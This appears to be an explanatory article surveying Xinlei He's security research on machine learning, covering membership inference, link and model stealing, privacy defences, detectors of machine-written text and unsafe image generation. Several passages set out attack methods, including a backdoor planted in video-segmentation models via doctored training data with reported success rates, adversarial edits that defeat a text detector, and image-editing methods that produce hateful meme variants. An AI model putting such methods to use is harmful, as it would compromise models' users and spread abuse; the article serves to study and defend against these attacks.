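# Xinlei He's research from machine learning privacy to generative-AI safety

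## Who is Xinlei He, and how does a security researcher study a machine learning model?

Xinlei He is a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. This gives it weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An outsider may be able to work out from a model's answers whose records it was trained on, copy the model by questioning it, or steer it into producing something harmful. Xinlei He's early papers on models mostly concern privacy, while later ones cover harmful images, machine-written text and large language models. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and they write answers by repeating that step.

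### Career and collaborators

Xinlei He earned a bachelor's degree in 2017 and a master's in January 2020 from Fudan University in Shanghai, with Yang Chen as his advisor for both. Most of the papers with Chen in Xinlei He's CV concern online social networks. DeepScan (2018) detects malicious accounts in location-based networks, and DatingSec (2021) detects them in dating apps. Both use machine learning to catch attackers, while his doctoral work studied attacks on machine learning models themselves.

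Xinlei He began a doctorate under Yang Zhang in February 2020 at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research centre in Saarbrücken, Germany, and defended the thesis, *Privacy Risk Assessment of Emerging Machine Learning Paradigms*, at Saarland University on 16 August 2023. The thesis brings together three privacy papers, each about a different way of training a model. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Contrastive learning needs no labels. It trains a model to give altered versions of the same item similar representations and different items dissimilar ones. A graph neural network learns from items and the connections between them, such as people and their friendships.

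Xinlei He became an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) in February 2024 and has since moved again. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still lists the Guangzhou affiliation in December 2025, while *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the Institute for Math and AI (IMAI) at Wuhan University in March 2026. The institute opened in June 2023 and works on mathematics, statistics, computer science and cybersecurity. The move probably happened around the turn of the year, but researchers revise papers after posting them, and a listed affiliation is only a rough guide to when a job started.

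Yang Zhang co-authored all seventeen conference papers on Xinlei He's CV, which runs to 2024. CISPA describes Zhang's field as trustworthy machine learning and the measurement of misinformation and hateful memes, and Xinlei He lists almost the same two interests. Michael Backes, who had earlier hosted Zhang as a postdoctoral researcher, co-authored ten of the seventeen papers. Yun Shen co-authored five, including a 2022 paper on copying graph neural networks.

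Two other regular co-authors each worked with Xinlei He on a different subject. Neil Zhenqiang Gong collaborated on two privacy attacks and later examined the thesis. Savvas Zannettou's four joint papers all deal with hostile or harmful content, including the output of text-to-image models, which make a picture from a written description. Xinlei He had therefore begun research on both privacy and harmful content before the doctorate ended, with partly different collaborators.

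The thesis explains who did what on three of Xinlei He's many joint papers. For example, Yang Zhang came up with the general idea of stealing links from graph neural networks, while Xinlei He designed the attacks, wrote the code and ran the evaluation.

Xinlei He wrote the later papers with new co-authors, often Zhen Sun, Yule Liu and Zongmin Zhang, who are all in Guangzhou. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing led the authorization paper. Xinlei He is now often the corresponding author, the person responsible for a paper, with Guangzhou researchers as first authors.

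Tianshuo Cong worked with Xinlei He in both periods. Cong wrote a 2022 paper with He and Yang Zhang on watermarking models against theft and, by then at Shandong University, co-authored a recent paper on auditing language models. He, Xu and colleagues' survey *Artificial intelligence security and privacy* has 29 authors, including Xinlei He as first author and Zhengyu Zhao, a member of the thesis committee.

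### A hospital, a classifier and a curious outsider

An invented example shows how the papers usually proceed. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, on 5,000 patient records, each with an age, some blood results and a doctor's diagnosis. Given a new record, the classifier returns its posteriors, the probabilities of the possible classes, such as 0.97 for diabetes, 0.02 for thyroid disease and 0.01 for neither. The hospital puts the classifier on a web page for other clinics to use. An outsider has obtained an acquaintance's blood results and wants to know whether the hospital treated that person.

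Security researchers start with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. This outsider wants to learn whether a given record was in the training data, a task called membership inference. They know the record itself and roughly what kind of classifier the hospital runs. They can send records to the web page and read the posteriors, but cannot see the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusted. This is called black-box access. A hospital technician with a copy of the model file would have white-box access, which includes the parameters, and might succeed where the outsider fails. Writing these assumptions down makes it harder to give the attacker help that no real outsider would have.

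The attack works because a model tends to fit the records it trained on more closely than new ones, so its posteriors for a former patient are often more lopsided than those for a stranger. The simplest version guesses "patient" whenever the top probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9.

In a better one, the outsider collects 2,000 similar records from a public source, trains an imitation of the hospital's classifier on half of them, and queries the imitation with all 2,000. Because the outsider knows which half was used for training, they can train a second, small model to tell the posteriors of members from those of non-members. They then apply that small model to the posteriors from the hospital's classifier. Researchers call the imitation a shadow model and its records shadow data.

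Next comes measurement, and the usual yardstick is AUC, a score for how well an attack or detector separates two groups. For membership inference,

AUC = P(score of a random member > score of a random non-member),

with ties counting half. Say the attack gives three real patients scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three strangers 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. There are nine ways to pair a patient with a stranger, and the patient has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect attack 1.

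AUC averages over everybody, but a blackmailer needs only a handful of near-certain cases. Papers therefore often add a stricter measure, the share of true members that the attack finds while wrongly naming at most one non-member in a thousand. One hospital's classifier may leak only because 5,000 training records were too few, so the researcher repeats the experiment on other models and datasets before drawing any general lesson.

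The last step is to test defences. The hospital could stop giving out probabilities and return only the most likely diagnosis. The researcher runs the attack again and also checks how the change affects the clinics, which can no longer tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. For the test to be fair, the attacker must be able to adapt too. An outsider who sees only diagnoses can send slightly altered copies of the record and measure how much alteration it takes to change the diagnosis, since records used in training often require more. Xinlei He's thesis includes such label-only attacks. Its chapters mostly follow the order described here, from threat model through attack and evaluation to defence, although the one on graph neural networks has no separate section on defences.

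Changing the outsider's goal in the threat model produces a different study. If the outsider wants a free copy of the classifier rather than information about a patient, the task becomes model stealing, and the researcher measures how closely the copy's predictions match the original's.

### The same steps in recent papers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, ask the hospital question about large language models. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Good problem sets are valuable and often private, so an owner may want to know whether someone else trained a model on them. The "attacker" here is an auditor with generous access: the released model's parameters, a copy of the model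 from before this training (or something close to it), and a working answer-checker, but not the training logs.

Older membership tests detect signs that a model has fitted a fixed piece of text. This training has no fixed text to fit, because the model produces the answers itself. Liu and colleagues compare the earlier and later versions of the model over many sampled answers, measuring how the success rate on a problem has changed and how far the probabilities behind the answers have drifted. Their method reaches an AUC of around 0.8, and at a strict false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it finds roughly ten times as many true members as the older methods.

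The test is weaker on problems that the earlier model could already solve, because training had little left to change. Of the countermeasures, altering the model's output after it was generated hid part of the signal, while standard adjustments to training helped little. An AUC of 0.8 still means that in about one pair out of five, the problem the model never trained on gets the higher score. The test is useful for deciding which problem sets deserve a closer look, but it is weak evidence that a company trained on any particular problem.

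The video segmentation paper studies models that trace an object through a video once a user has pointed to it. The assumed attacker downloads such a model, trains it further on doctored footage to add a backdoor, and releases it on a public platform. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen visual pattern, called the trigger, is in the frame. In this attack, the trigger makes the object's outline disappear.

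Zongmin Zhang and colleagues first tried a classic backdoor method, which worked less than 5% of the time. The doctored training had barely changed how the model processed frames containing the trigger, and the user's pointing still directed it to the real object. Their own method trains the two halves of the model separately. The image-reading half first learns to give triggered frames a distinct internal representation, and the outline-drawing half then learns to turn that representation into an empty outline. With 5% of the training data doctored, the trigger worked 95.3% of the time on one standard dataset when users pointed with a single click. Five existing defences were largely ineffective.

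*Chain-of-Authorization* is a defence paper. An office assistant built on a large language model may have access to both payroll files and public documents, with no built-in way to tell who may see which. Yang Li and colleagues attach permission labels to users, documents and tools, then train the model to write a short check before every answer, stating which permissions the request needs, which ones the user holds, and whether to proceed. The harder cases involve users who hold a valid permission that doesn't cover the request.

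The paper reports near-zero success for unauthorized requests and calls accuracy on permitted ones "nearly identical" to that of ordinary further training. This is true on some tests, such as a reading-comprehension set where the smallest model scored 84.68% against 86.64%. But on a general-knowledge exam, one of the three models scored 57.00% against 67.32%, a drop of about ten points that a company would notice.

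*IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest argument for measuring across several models. Some tools can now turn a single photograph into a convincing fake video. To prevent this, the owner can add faint noise to the photograph before posting it, designed to spoil any video made from it. The adversary sees only the posted picture, does not know which protection the owner used, and may compress the file before making a video. Xiaofeng Li and colleagues tested each of five protection methods on 500 images and four video generators. Every method could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255.

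Two random samples of videos made from *unprotected* pictures already differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers measured that difference many times and used its 95th percentile as the threshold for a meaningful difference. Only four of the twenty pairings of protection method and generator exceeded it, by factors of 1.1 to 1.6. No method affected the one commercial generator. Mist, the method with the broadest effect, also damaged the pictures most, and on one generator its protection disappeared after ordinary compression. The abstract slightly overstates the results when it reports that simple processing breaks the few effective cases, because the method I2VGuard survived all three kinds of processing tested on the generator Wan. Many earlier papers had tested a protection only on the generator it was tuned for, so they could not have shown how rarely it carries over to another.

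## What did the privacy papers show that models give away?

The oldest of the three papers in Xinlei He's thesis is about graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, Xinlei He, Jia and colleagues (2020) showed that an outsider who sees only a graph neural network's posteriors, the probabilities it outputs, can often work out which pairs of nodes were linked in the training graph. They called this link stealing and presented it at USENIX Security in 2021. The models in this and the other doctoral papers were tiny by 2026 standards, so their leakage figures do not carry over to current systems.

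### Stealing links from a graph

A graph neural network classifies a node by mixing its features with those of its neighbours. In the standard design, each layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW),

where H holds the current features of all the nodes, Â averages each node with its neighbours, W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Suppose two users have links only to each other, and one has the feature value 1 and the other 0. After one round of averaging both have the value 0.5, and the network gives them identical posteriors. Most nodes have other neighbours too, so the match is rarely exact, but linked nodes still tend to end up with similar posteriors.

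The simplest attack therefore measures how far apart two nodes' posteriors are. Xinlei He and the other researchers tried eight distance measures, and correlation distance worked best. It is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of probabilities, so it ranges from 0, for lists that rise and fall together, to 2, for exact opposites. In a three-class model, the posteriors (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are about 0.01 apart, while (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) are 1.5 apart. The attacker would guess that only the first pair is linked.

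The paper uses a security company as its example of an attacker. A social network trains a fake-account detector with the company's tool, then sends the company some of the detector's posteriors for debugging. The company may also know the nodes' attributes, know some of the real links, or have a comparable graph, called the shadow dataset. It can have any combination of these three, including none, so there are eight kinds of attacker, and the researchers designed an attack for each.

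An attacker who knows some real links can use them to train a small classifier that recognises linked pairs. An attacker with a shadow graph can train a graph network on it, learn what linked pairs look like there, and use that to identify linked pairs in the target's graph. An attacker with node attributes can train a reference model on the attributes alone. If the target model's outputs for two nodes are more similar than the reference model's, the extra similarity probably came from a link.

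The researchers tested the attacks on eight datasets, three of them citation networks and five chemical. These are the AUCs on two of the eight, using the best shadow graph where the attacker has one:

| What the attacker has besides posteriors | Citeseer (citations) | ENZYMES (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| A shadow graph | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| Part of the real graph | 0.973 | 0.882 |
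| Part of the real graph and node attributes | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.698 |

Given part of the real graph and the node attributes, the attack exceeded 0.95 on every dataset except ENZYMES. Adding a shadow graph made the attack worse. The shadow graph usually has a different number of classes, so the attacker has to drop the features that depend on that number, and losing them hurt the attack more than the extra data helped.

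Most of the attacks also beat a conventional method that predicts missing links from the known ones. Friends of friends are often friends, so an attacker could guess many links without any model. The better results show that the posteriors provided additional information about the links.

The results look less alarming for a real network, where links are rare, because half of the pairs in each test were linked. On Citeseer, an automatic split into close and distant pairs found 99.1% of the links with a precision of 78.8%, which implies that it also flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. If only one pair in a thousand were linked, the same rates would produce about 270 flagged pairs for every real link found. None of the eight datasets was a social network, although friendships are the paper's main privacy example.

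The researchers tested a defence in which the model output only its two largest posteriors, but they judged it too weak. When the attacker had part of the real graph, the defence lowered the attack's AUC from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer and from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS, one of the chemical datasets.

*Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) later proposed ten attacks on inductive networks, which can classify nodes that were not in the training graph. It found that posteriors can expose "surprising" links that conventional prediction misses. Attacks based on similarity still overlook linked nodes whose posteriors differ, so Yuxing Zhang's *LinkThief* (2024) added information about the structure around each pair of nodes to find them.

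### Contrastive learning and Talos

Xinlei He and Yang Zhang's paper on contrastive learning, presented at the CCS security conference in 2021, compared two kinds of leak in image models. Contrastive training crops, recolours and blurs each image to make two altered copies. The encoder, the part of the network that learns to match these copies, turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. The model's owner then freezes the encoder and trains a single layer on top of it to classify images.

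Contrastive models leaked less about membership than supervised ones, which learn from labelled images throughout. Xinlei He's thesis gives the example of CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes. The attack correctly sorted members from non-members 93.1% of the time on a supervised model and 62.5% on a contrastive one, where guessing would get 50%. Overfitting, usually measured as the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, was 67.8 percentage points for the supervised model and 24.9 for the contrastive one. The contrastive model had less opportunity to memorise the original pictures because only its final layer had trained on them, while its encoder had trained on constantly changing copies.

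Attribute inference showed the opposite pattern, with the contrastive model leaking more than the supervised one. The attacker sees a representation but not the photograph, as might happen when a phone runs the first part of a model and sends the result to a server. The attacker also learns from other representations labelled with the sensitive trait. On UTKFace, a collection of over 23,000 faces, the models classified gender and the attacker tried to infer race, in five categories. The attack was right 70.1% of the time on the contrastive model and 42.2% on the supervised one. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 42.1%, so the supervised model leaked practically nothing.

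The two models were about equally accurate at their official task, at 85.8% for the contrastive model and 87.5% for the supervised one. But a model trained only to separate men from women can discard most other information about a face, while the contrastive encoder keeps much more of it because it is trained to distinguish each picture from all the others. Xinlei He later used such representations to study how hateful memes evolve.

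Talos, the paper's defence, tries to remove one chosen trait from the representation during training. It adds a second classifier that tries to infer the trait, and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail:

encoder loss = contrastive loss − λ × trait classifier's loss.

Training lowers the encoder's loss, and the minus sign means that this loss falls when the trait classifier does badly. The classifier and the encoder learn in alternate passes through the data. λ sets how much hiding the trait counts in the encoder's loss, and values of 2 or 3 worked well on most datasets.

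On UTKFace, Talos cut the attack's accuracy from 70.1% to 60.2% while preserving accuracy on the gender task. Guessing achieves 42.1%, so Talos removed only about a third of the leak. An older defence called Olympus hid traits better, but it retrained the whole model on the original images, which made the model vulnerable to membership inference again. On a set of photographs of places, membership inference was right 63.1% of the time against Olympus and 51.3% against Talos. Talos also needs training images labelled with the sensitive trait, so an owner who has no race labels, or who didn't think of race as a risk, cannot use it to hide race.

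### Semi-Leak and memorisation without overfitting

The contrastive results fit the usual explanation of membership inference, that models leak because they overfit. In 2022, Xinlei He, Hongbin Liu, Neil Zhenqiang Gong and Yang Zhang presented *Semi-Leak* at the computer vision conference ECCV. The paper found a case that overfitting does not explain.

The paper studies semi-supervised image models, which are trained on unlabelled pictures and only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled ones. For each unlabelled picture, training makes a lightly altered copy and a heavily altered one. If the model's confidence in its prediction for the light copy is high enough (at least 95% in FixMatch, one of the three methods tested), training uses that prediction as the label for the heavy copy. This trains the model to make matching predictions for altered versions of the same picture.

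The attack tests for that practice. The attacker makes ten light and ten heavy copies of a picture, sends all twenty to the model, and measures how similar the posteriors are among the light copies, among the heavy copies, and between the two groups. A small classifier, trained beforehand on an imitation of the target model, uses the resulting 300 numbers to decide whether the picture was in the training data. On CIFAR10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR100, the attack reached an AUC of 0.780 against a FixMatch model with 500 labelled pictures, compared with 0.722 for the best older attack.

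Throughout training, these models were almost exactly as accurate on new pictures as on their own training data, so an owner who checked for overfitting in the normal way would have found nothing wrong. This is expected because the models never saw the true labels of most training pictures. They learned from their own guesses, right or wrong, and became confident in them. On the unlabelled pictures in one CIFAR100 test, an older attack that looks at the probability of the *correct* class had an AUC of 0.370, worse than random guessing. An attack that looks only at how concentrated the posteriors are, whichever class they favour, had an AUC of 0.894.

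The thesis compares four defences on a single FixMatch model, trained on CIFAR100 with 4,000 labelled pictures:

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Attack's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 0.918 |
| Stop training early | 49.0% | 0.695 |
| Reveal only the largest posterior | 53.0% | 0.906 |
| Average four models | 54.9% | 0.905 |
| Differentially private training | 3.4% | 0.598 |

Stopping after 70% of the planned training gave the best trade-off, because most of the leak developed late. Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise, left the model almost useless in this test. But the noise was far too small to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, so something else probably caused the poor performance, and the test is weak evidence against the technique.

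Another experiment suggests a remedy that sacrifices less accuracy. The standard training setup used seven unlabelled pictures for every labelled one at each step. In a CIFAR100 model with 500 labelled pictures, reducing this to four lowered the attack's AUC from 0.874 to 0.785, while accuracy fell only from 27.6% to 27.3%. Both accuracies are low, however, and the same change might reduce accuracy more in a better model.

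### Copying the model itself

Other papers from the same years deal with model stealing. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and earlier researchers had shown that an attacker with enough of the model's answers can solve for the weights exactly. With larger networks, attackers usually train a copy on the answers instead. Stealing can also help with a privacy attack. The membership attacks in the thesis assume an imitation with the same architecture as the target, and an attacker who does not know the architecture may be able to extract it first.

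Yun Shen, Xinlei He, Han and Yang Zhang studied the theft of inductive graph neural networks in a paper at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, with Shen and Xinlei He as equal first authors. These networks accept new nodes, so an attacker can query one with their own graph. *Cont-Steal*, a CVPR 2023 paper by Sha, Xinlei He and colleagues, studied the theft of image encoders. An encoder returns a representation instead of class probabilities, and *Cont-Steal* uses contrastive learning to train the copy, pulling its representation of each image towards the target's.

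*SSLGuard*, which Tianshuo Cong, Xinlei He and Yang Zhang presented at CCS in 2022, describes a way for owners to watermark their encoders. The owner plants a hidden pattern in the encoder and can later look for it in a suspected copy, which helps to prove a theft but does not prevent one.

*ML-Doctor* (USENIX Security 2022), by Yugeng Liu, Rui Wen and colleagues including Xinlei He, was the first broad comparison in this line of work. It assessed different inference attacks together. Results from separate papers are hard to compare. Even within the thesis, the chapter on contrastive learning reports accuracy, while the one on semi-supervised learning reports AUC, and the models were trained differently.

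### Membership inference on language models in 2025 and 2026

A large language model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times in pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker can still tell whether a text was in the training data. The team was from Google DeepMind and several universities, with two members at CISPA. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack compares how well the models trained on a given text predict it with how well the others do, then checks which group the target model resembles.

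When the target model had made a single pass over the amount of text recommended for its size, the attack's highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Going from 128 reference models to 256 improved the attack by only 0.2%, so adding more would probably not have helped. The attack worked better when the target had trained on the same text more than once. For a 44-million-parameter model, one pass over a whole dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes over half of it gave 0.744.

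Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on pre-trained language models. Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies took their non-members from text dated after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could score well just by detecting newer text. In their own experiment, they drew members and non-members at random from the same collection.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that attacks on large pre-trained models often fail, but that models are significantly more vulnerable after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

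The reinforcement-learning paper that Xinlei He co-wrote also deals with later training on a small dataset. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO Privacy Is at Risk*, its first version, presented the method as an attack, and the authors later recast it as an audit. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common method of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each answer in the group that the model writes for one problem earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training weights it by its advantage:

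advantage = (r − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

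This explains why the attack works better on some problems than others. Against a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUC of 0.877 on problems where training had changed the success rate or left it between zero and perfect. On problems the model had always solved, the attack's AUC was 0.525, close to guessing. False alarms tended to be easy problems outside the training set that the model had improved on anyway.

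The researchers trained for 60 passes over a small set of competition problems, and early in training the attack did little better than chance. If a company makes only a few passes, its training problems might be much harder to detect. The strictest result also rests on few cases. Across four models, the attack identified 7% to 15% of the problems used in training at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, but the breakdown covers only 508 problems, so a single false alarm would exceed that rate. In effect, the figure is the share of training problems found before the first false alarm.

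*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports another test that, on several reasoning models, reliably separates problems used in RLVR training from unseen ones. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence. Standard differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but in GRPO the answers to one problem depend on each other, because changing one reward changes every advantage in the group. The paper therefore treats a problem and all its answers as a single record, caps their joint influence on each training step, and adds noise. A tighter cap hides more but limits how much the model can learn from any one problem.

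## When and how did harmful content and misuse enter the work?

Xinlei He studied hostile behaviour online throughout the doctorate, alongside privacy attacks. USENIX Security accepted the link-stealing paper in September 2020, and a journal accepted DatingSec, a paper on malicious dating-app accounts, in January 2021. A paper on anti-China sentiment online was accepted in March 2022 and one on hateful memes in November 2022, nine months before Xinlei He defended a thesis on privacy. *Semi-Leak*, on privacy, and *Cont-Steal*, on model theft, date from between March 2022 and the defence.

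DatingSec is weak evidence of a new interest, because it continued the account-detection work from Fudan. The other two papers look more like the start of one, but they still dealt with human-made content. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Xinlei He and several co-authors began to study model-generated text and then images.

### Tracing a hateful meme

*On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2022) links the two lines of work technically. Memes are hard to moderate because people keep changing them. If someone gives a known hateful figure a politician's face or a national flag, a filter that looks for copies of the original misses the new version. In the paper, Yiting Qu, Xinlei He, Shannon Pierson, Michael Backes, Yang Zhang and Savvas Zannettou tried to find such variants with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their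 captions by contrastive learning.

CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a picture gets a list similar to that of a matching description. The researchers found that these lists combine in a fairly regular way:

numbers for a variant ≈ numbers for the original meme + numbers for what someone added.

The added part can be another image or text. For example, a researcher can add CLIP's numbers for a country's name to its numbers for the meme, then search a collection for the picture whose numbers are closest to the sum. That picture is likely to be a version of the meme aimed at that country.

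The team applied this method to an antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant, using images from the anonymous message board 4chan. They found 3,321 variants, some linked to particular countries, people or organisations, and checked the method's accuracy by hand. They suggest that software could flag possible new variants for human moderators to verify. Human review matters because software can't tell from resemblance alone whether the poster was spreading the caricature or condemning it.

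The memes paper relies on a property that had been a weakness in the privacy work. Contrastive encoders keep extra detail, which had revealed people's race and now let researchers connect unlabelled pictures. The privacy paper attacked different models, small encoders trained on images alone. But Xinlei He also co-wrote a paper on attacking CLIP-type encoders by poisoning their training data, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted in April 2023.

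### Unsafe images from text-to-image models

*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), by Yiting Qu, Xinyue Shen, Xinlei He, Michael Backes, Savvas Zannettou and Yang Zhang, measured how often text-to-image models produce harmful pictures. The team tested Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and a demonstration version of DALL·E 2 with four sets of prompts. Three sets were likely to lead to harmful images. They came from 4chan, sentence templates, and Lexica, a site where people share prompts and the resulting pictures. The fourth set was ordinary captions from COCO, a standard image collection.

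The researchers sorted unsafe images into five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. They trained a classifier on CLIP's representations, with a separate output for each category, and counted an image as unsafe if it fell into any of them. By this measure, 14.56% of all generated images were unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest share, at 18.92%.

Most of the prompt sets were chosen for their risk, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary user would have met an unsafe picture. They also depend on how the team defined "unsafe". The definition included political images, which many people would not consider unsafe in the way violent ones are, and a narrower definition would have given a lower total. The comparison between models is more informative, because all four received the same prompts and the same classifier judged their images.

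A second experiment tested whether someone could use Stable Diffusion to make new versions of a hateful meme aimed at a chosen person or community. The team tried three existing image-editing methods, DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and SDEdit, and counted an output as a success only if it showed features of both the original meme and the target. DreamBooth did best, with 24% of its images succeeding, and the researchers judged the results comparable to variants that people had made and posted. That success rate would not hinder an attacker much, because they can generate many images and post only the ones that work.

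The proposed remedies are for developers to remove harmful pictures from the training data, for services to block harmful prompts, and for a safety filter to check each image before the user sees it. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the prompt and image filters, so platforms would also need to filter uploaded pictures. In a press release carried by the science news service idw, Qu called for "a trade-off between freedom and security of content" but favoured strict regulation to keep harmful images from spreading on mainstream platforms.

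### A language model against toxic text

In *You Only Prompt Once* (2023), Xinlei He, Zannettou and colleagues used language models to moderate text. Retraining a whole model for each moderation task takes a lot of computation, so they left the model unchanged and trained only a short prefix, a set of numbers placed in front of every input. They trained one prefix to recognise toxic posts, another to find the toxic words in a post, and a third to rewrite a post politely.

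For the second task, the model rewrites the post without its toxic parts, and a simple program compares the two versions to find what was removed. This method scored 0.643, practically the same as the best earlier method's 0.640, but needed much less training time. The gain in recognising toxic posts was larger, averaging around 10% over the baselines. On one dataset, rewriting lowered the average toxicity score from 0.775 to 0.213 while largely keeping the meaning. According to the paper, the same technique could be trained to make text more toxic.

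### How detectors of machine-written text work

A teacher may need to know whether a student or a machine wrote an essay, even if nothing in it is harmful. In *MGTBench*, Xinlei He, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared 13 ways of telling machine-written text from human writing. Earlier studies had tested their detectors on different models and datasets, which made the scores hard to compare.

Eight of the 13 methods are metric-based. They run the text through a language model and calculate a statistic, such as how predictable the words are. The simplest uses the average log-likelihood,

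score = (1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it),

where n is the number of words and p is the probability that the language model gave to each one. Suppose a four-word phrase gets the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Its score is about −1.4. A less predictable phrase, with 0.2, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.1, scores about −3.5. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a higher score suggests a machine. On the student essays in MGTBench, a threshold of −3.0 separated human writing well from the output of different models.

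The other five methods are mostly model-based, meaning that a smaller language model learns from labelled examples of both kinds of writing. It can pick up many features at once, but what it learns depends heavily on the choice of examples.

The team took 1,000 human texts from each of three sources (essays, short stories from Reddit and Reuters news articles) and had six language models write on the same subjects. They scored the detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written, with recall R, the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags:

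F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A perfect detector scores 1. One that calls everything machine-written scores 0.667 if half the texts are human, so scores near that level mean little. These are some of the results on essays:

| Detector | ChatGPT | Claude | StableLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.968 | 0.834 | 0.665 |
| GPTZero, a commercial service | 0.980 | 0.870 | 0.486 |
| Classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 0.353 | 0.009 | 0.774 |
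| Classifier trained on older ChatGPT answers | 0.742 | 0.057 | 0.491 |
| Classifier trained on the same model's essays | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.997 |

Detection remains unsolved despite the strong result in the last row. The classifiers in the two rows above it were trained on other models' writing or on other kinds of text, and they missed nearly everything Claude wrote. All the models in the table are also several generations old, so a school can't use these scores to judge how well a detector works on essays written with a current model.

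Detectors usually needed only about 200 words of text to come close to their best performance. With only ten training examples, log-likelihood scored 0.967 on essays by ChatGLM, a Chinese model, because it has little to learn beyond a threshold. The trained classifier scored 0.121 with ten examples and 0.984 with the full set.

Deliberate evasion was more damaging. In tests on ChatGPT's essays, the best classifier withstood paraphrasing and randomly inserted spaces, but small changes chosen to fool it lowered its F1 score from 0.993 to about 0.02.

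### Unfamiliar writers and subjects

The main objection to detectors is that they fail when the writing model or the topic changes, and MGTBench partly supports both claims. A log-likelihood detector fitted to Reuters articles scored only 0.335 on the Reddit stories, because the best threshold for news is wrong for fiction. Trained classifiers handled a change of topic better. The score of one trained on essays fell by only 0.010 on stories, though it fell by 0.144 on news. When the writing model changed, metric-based methods such as log-likelihood varied less than trained classifiers.

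Other groups found the same difficulty. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) conclude in *M4GT-Bench* that good detection usually requires training data from the same domain and the same generators. *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) reports that a detector trained on the combined output of all the other generators tested could not generalise to GPT-3 and GPT-4. Detectors did generalise between some of the other generators, which suggests that the output of different models shares some detectable features.

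Liu, Zhong and colleagues addressed the objection directly in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024). Xinlei He is the corresponding author, and his former advisors, Yang Chen and Yang Zhang, are co-authors. The dataset has 749,000 samples of academic and encyclopaedic writing from the sciences, humanities and social sciences. Five language models produced the machine versions by polishing human texts. The task is therefore closer to detecting that a student used a chatbot to improve a draft than to detecting that a chatbot wrote the essay, and a school might treat these as different offences.

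When the training and test texts came from the same field and the same model, the best classifier scored at least 0.981. Binoculars, a recent metric-based detector, scored between 0.680 and 0.923 and did worst on text from OpenAI's models. The metric-based methods also performed poorly on OpenAI's models when the researchers fitted them to another model's output. This result is less encouraging than the earlier finding that such methods transfer well between models, perhaps because a polished human draft stays closer to human writing than an essay generated from scratch.

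The researchers also tested whether the detectors could identify which model had produced a text. The metric-based methods performed close to guessing, since a single number can hardly distinguish six possible sources. The best classifier scored 0.815 within the humanities and 0.883 within the sciences. Training it on one field and testing it on the other lowered the score to 0.727 in one direction and 0.674 in the other.

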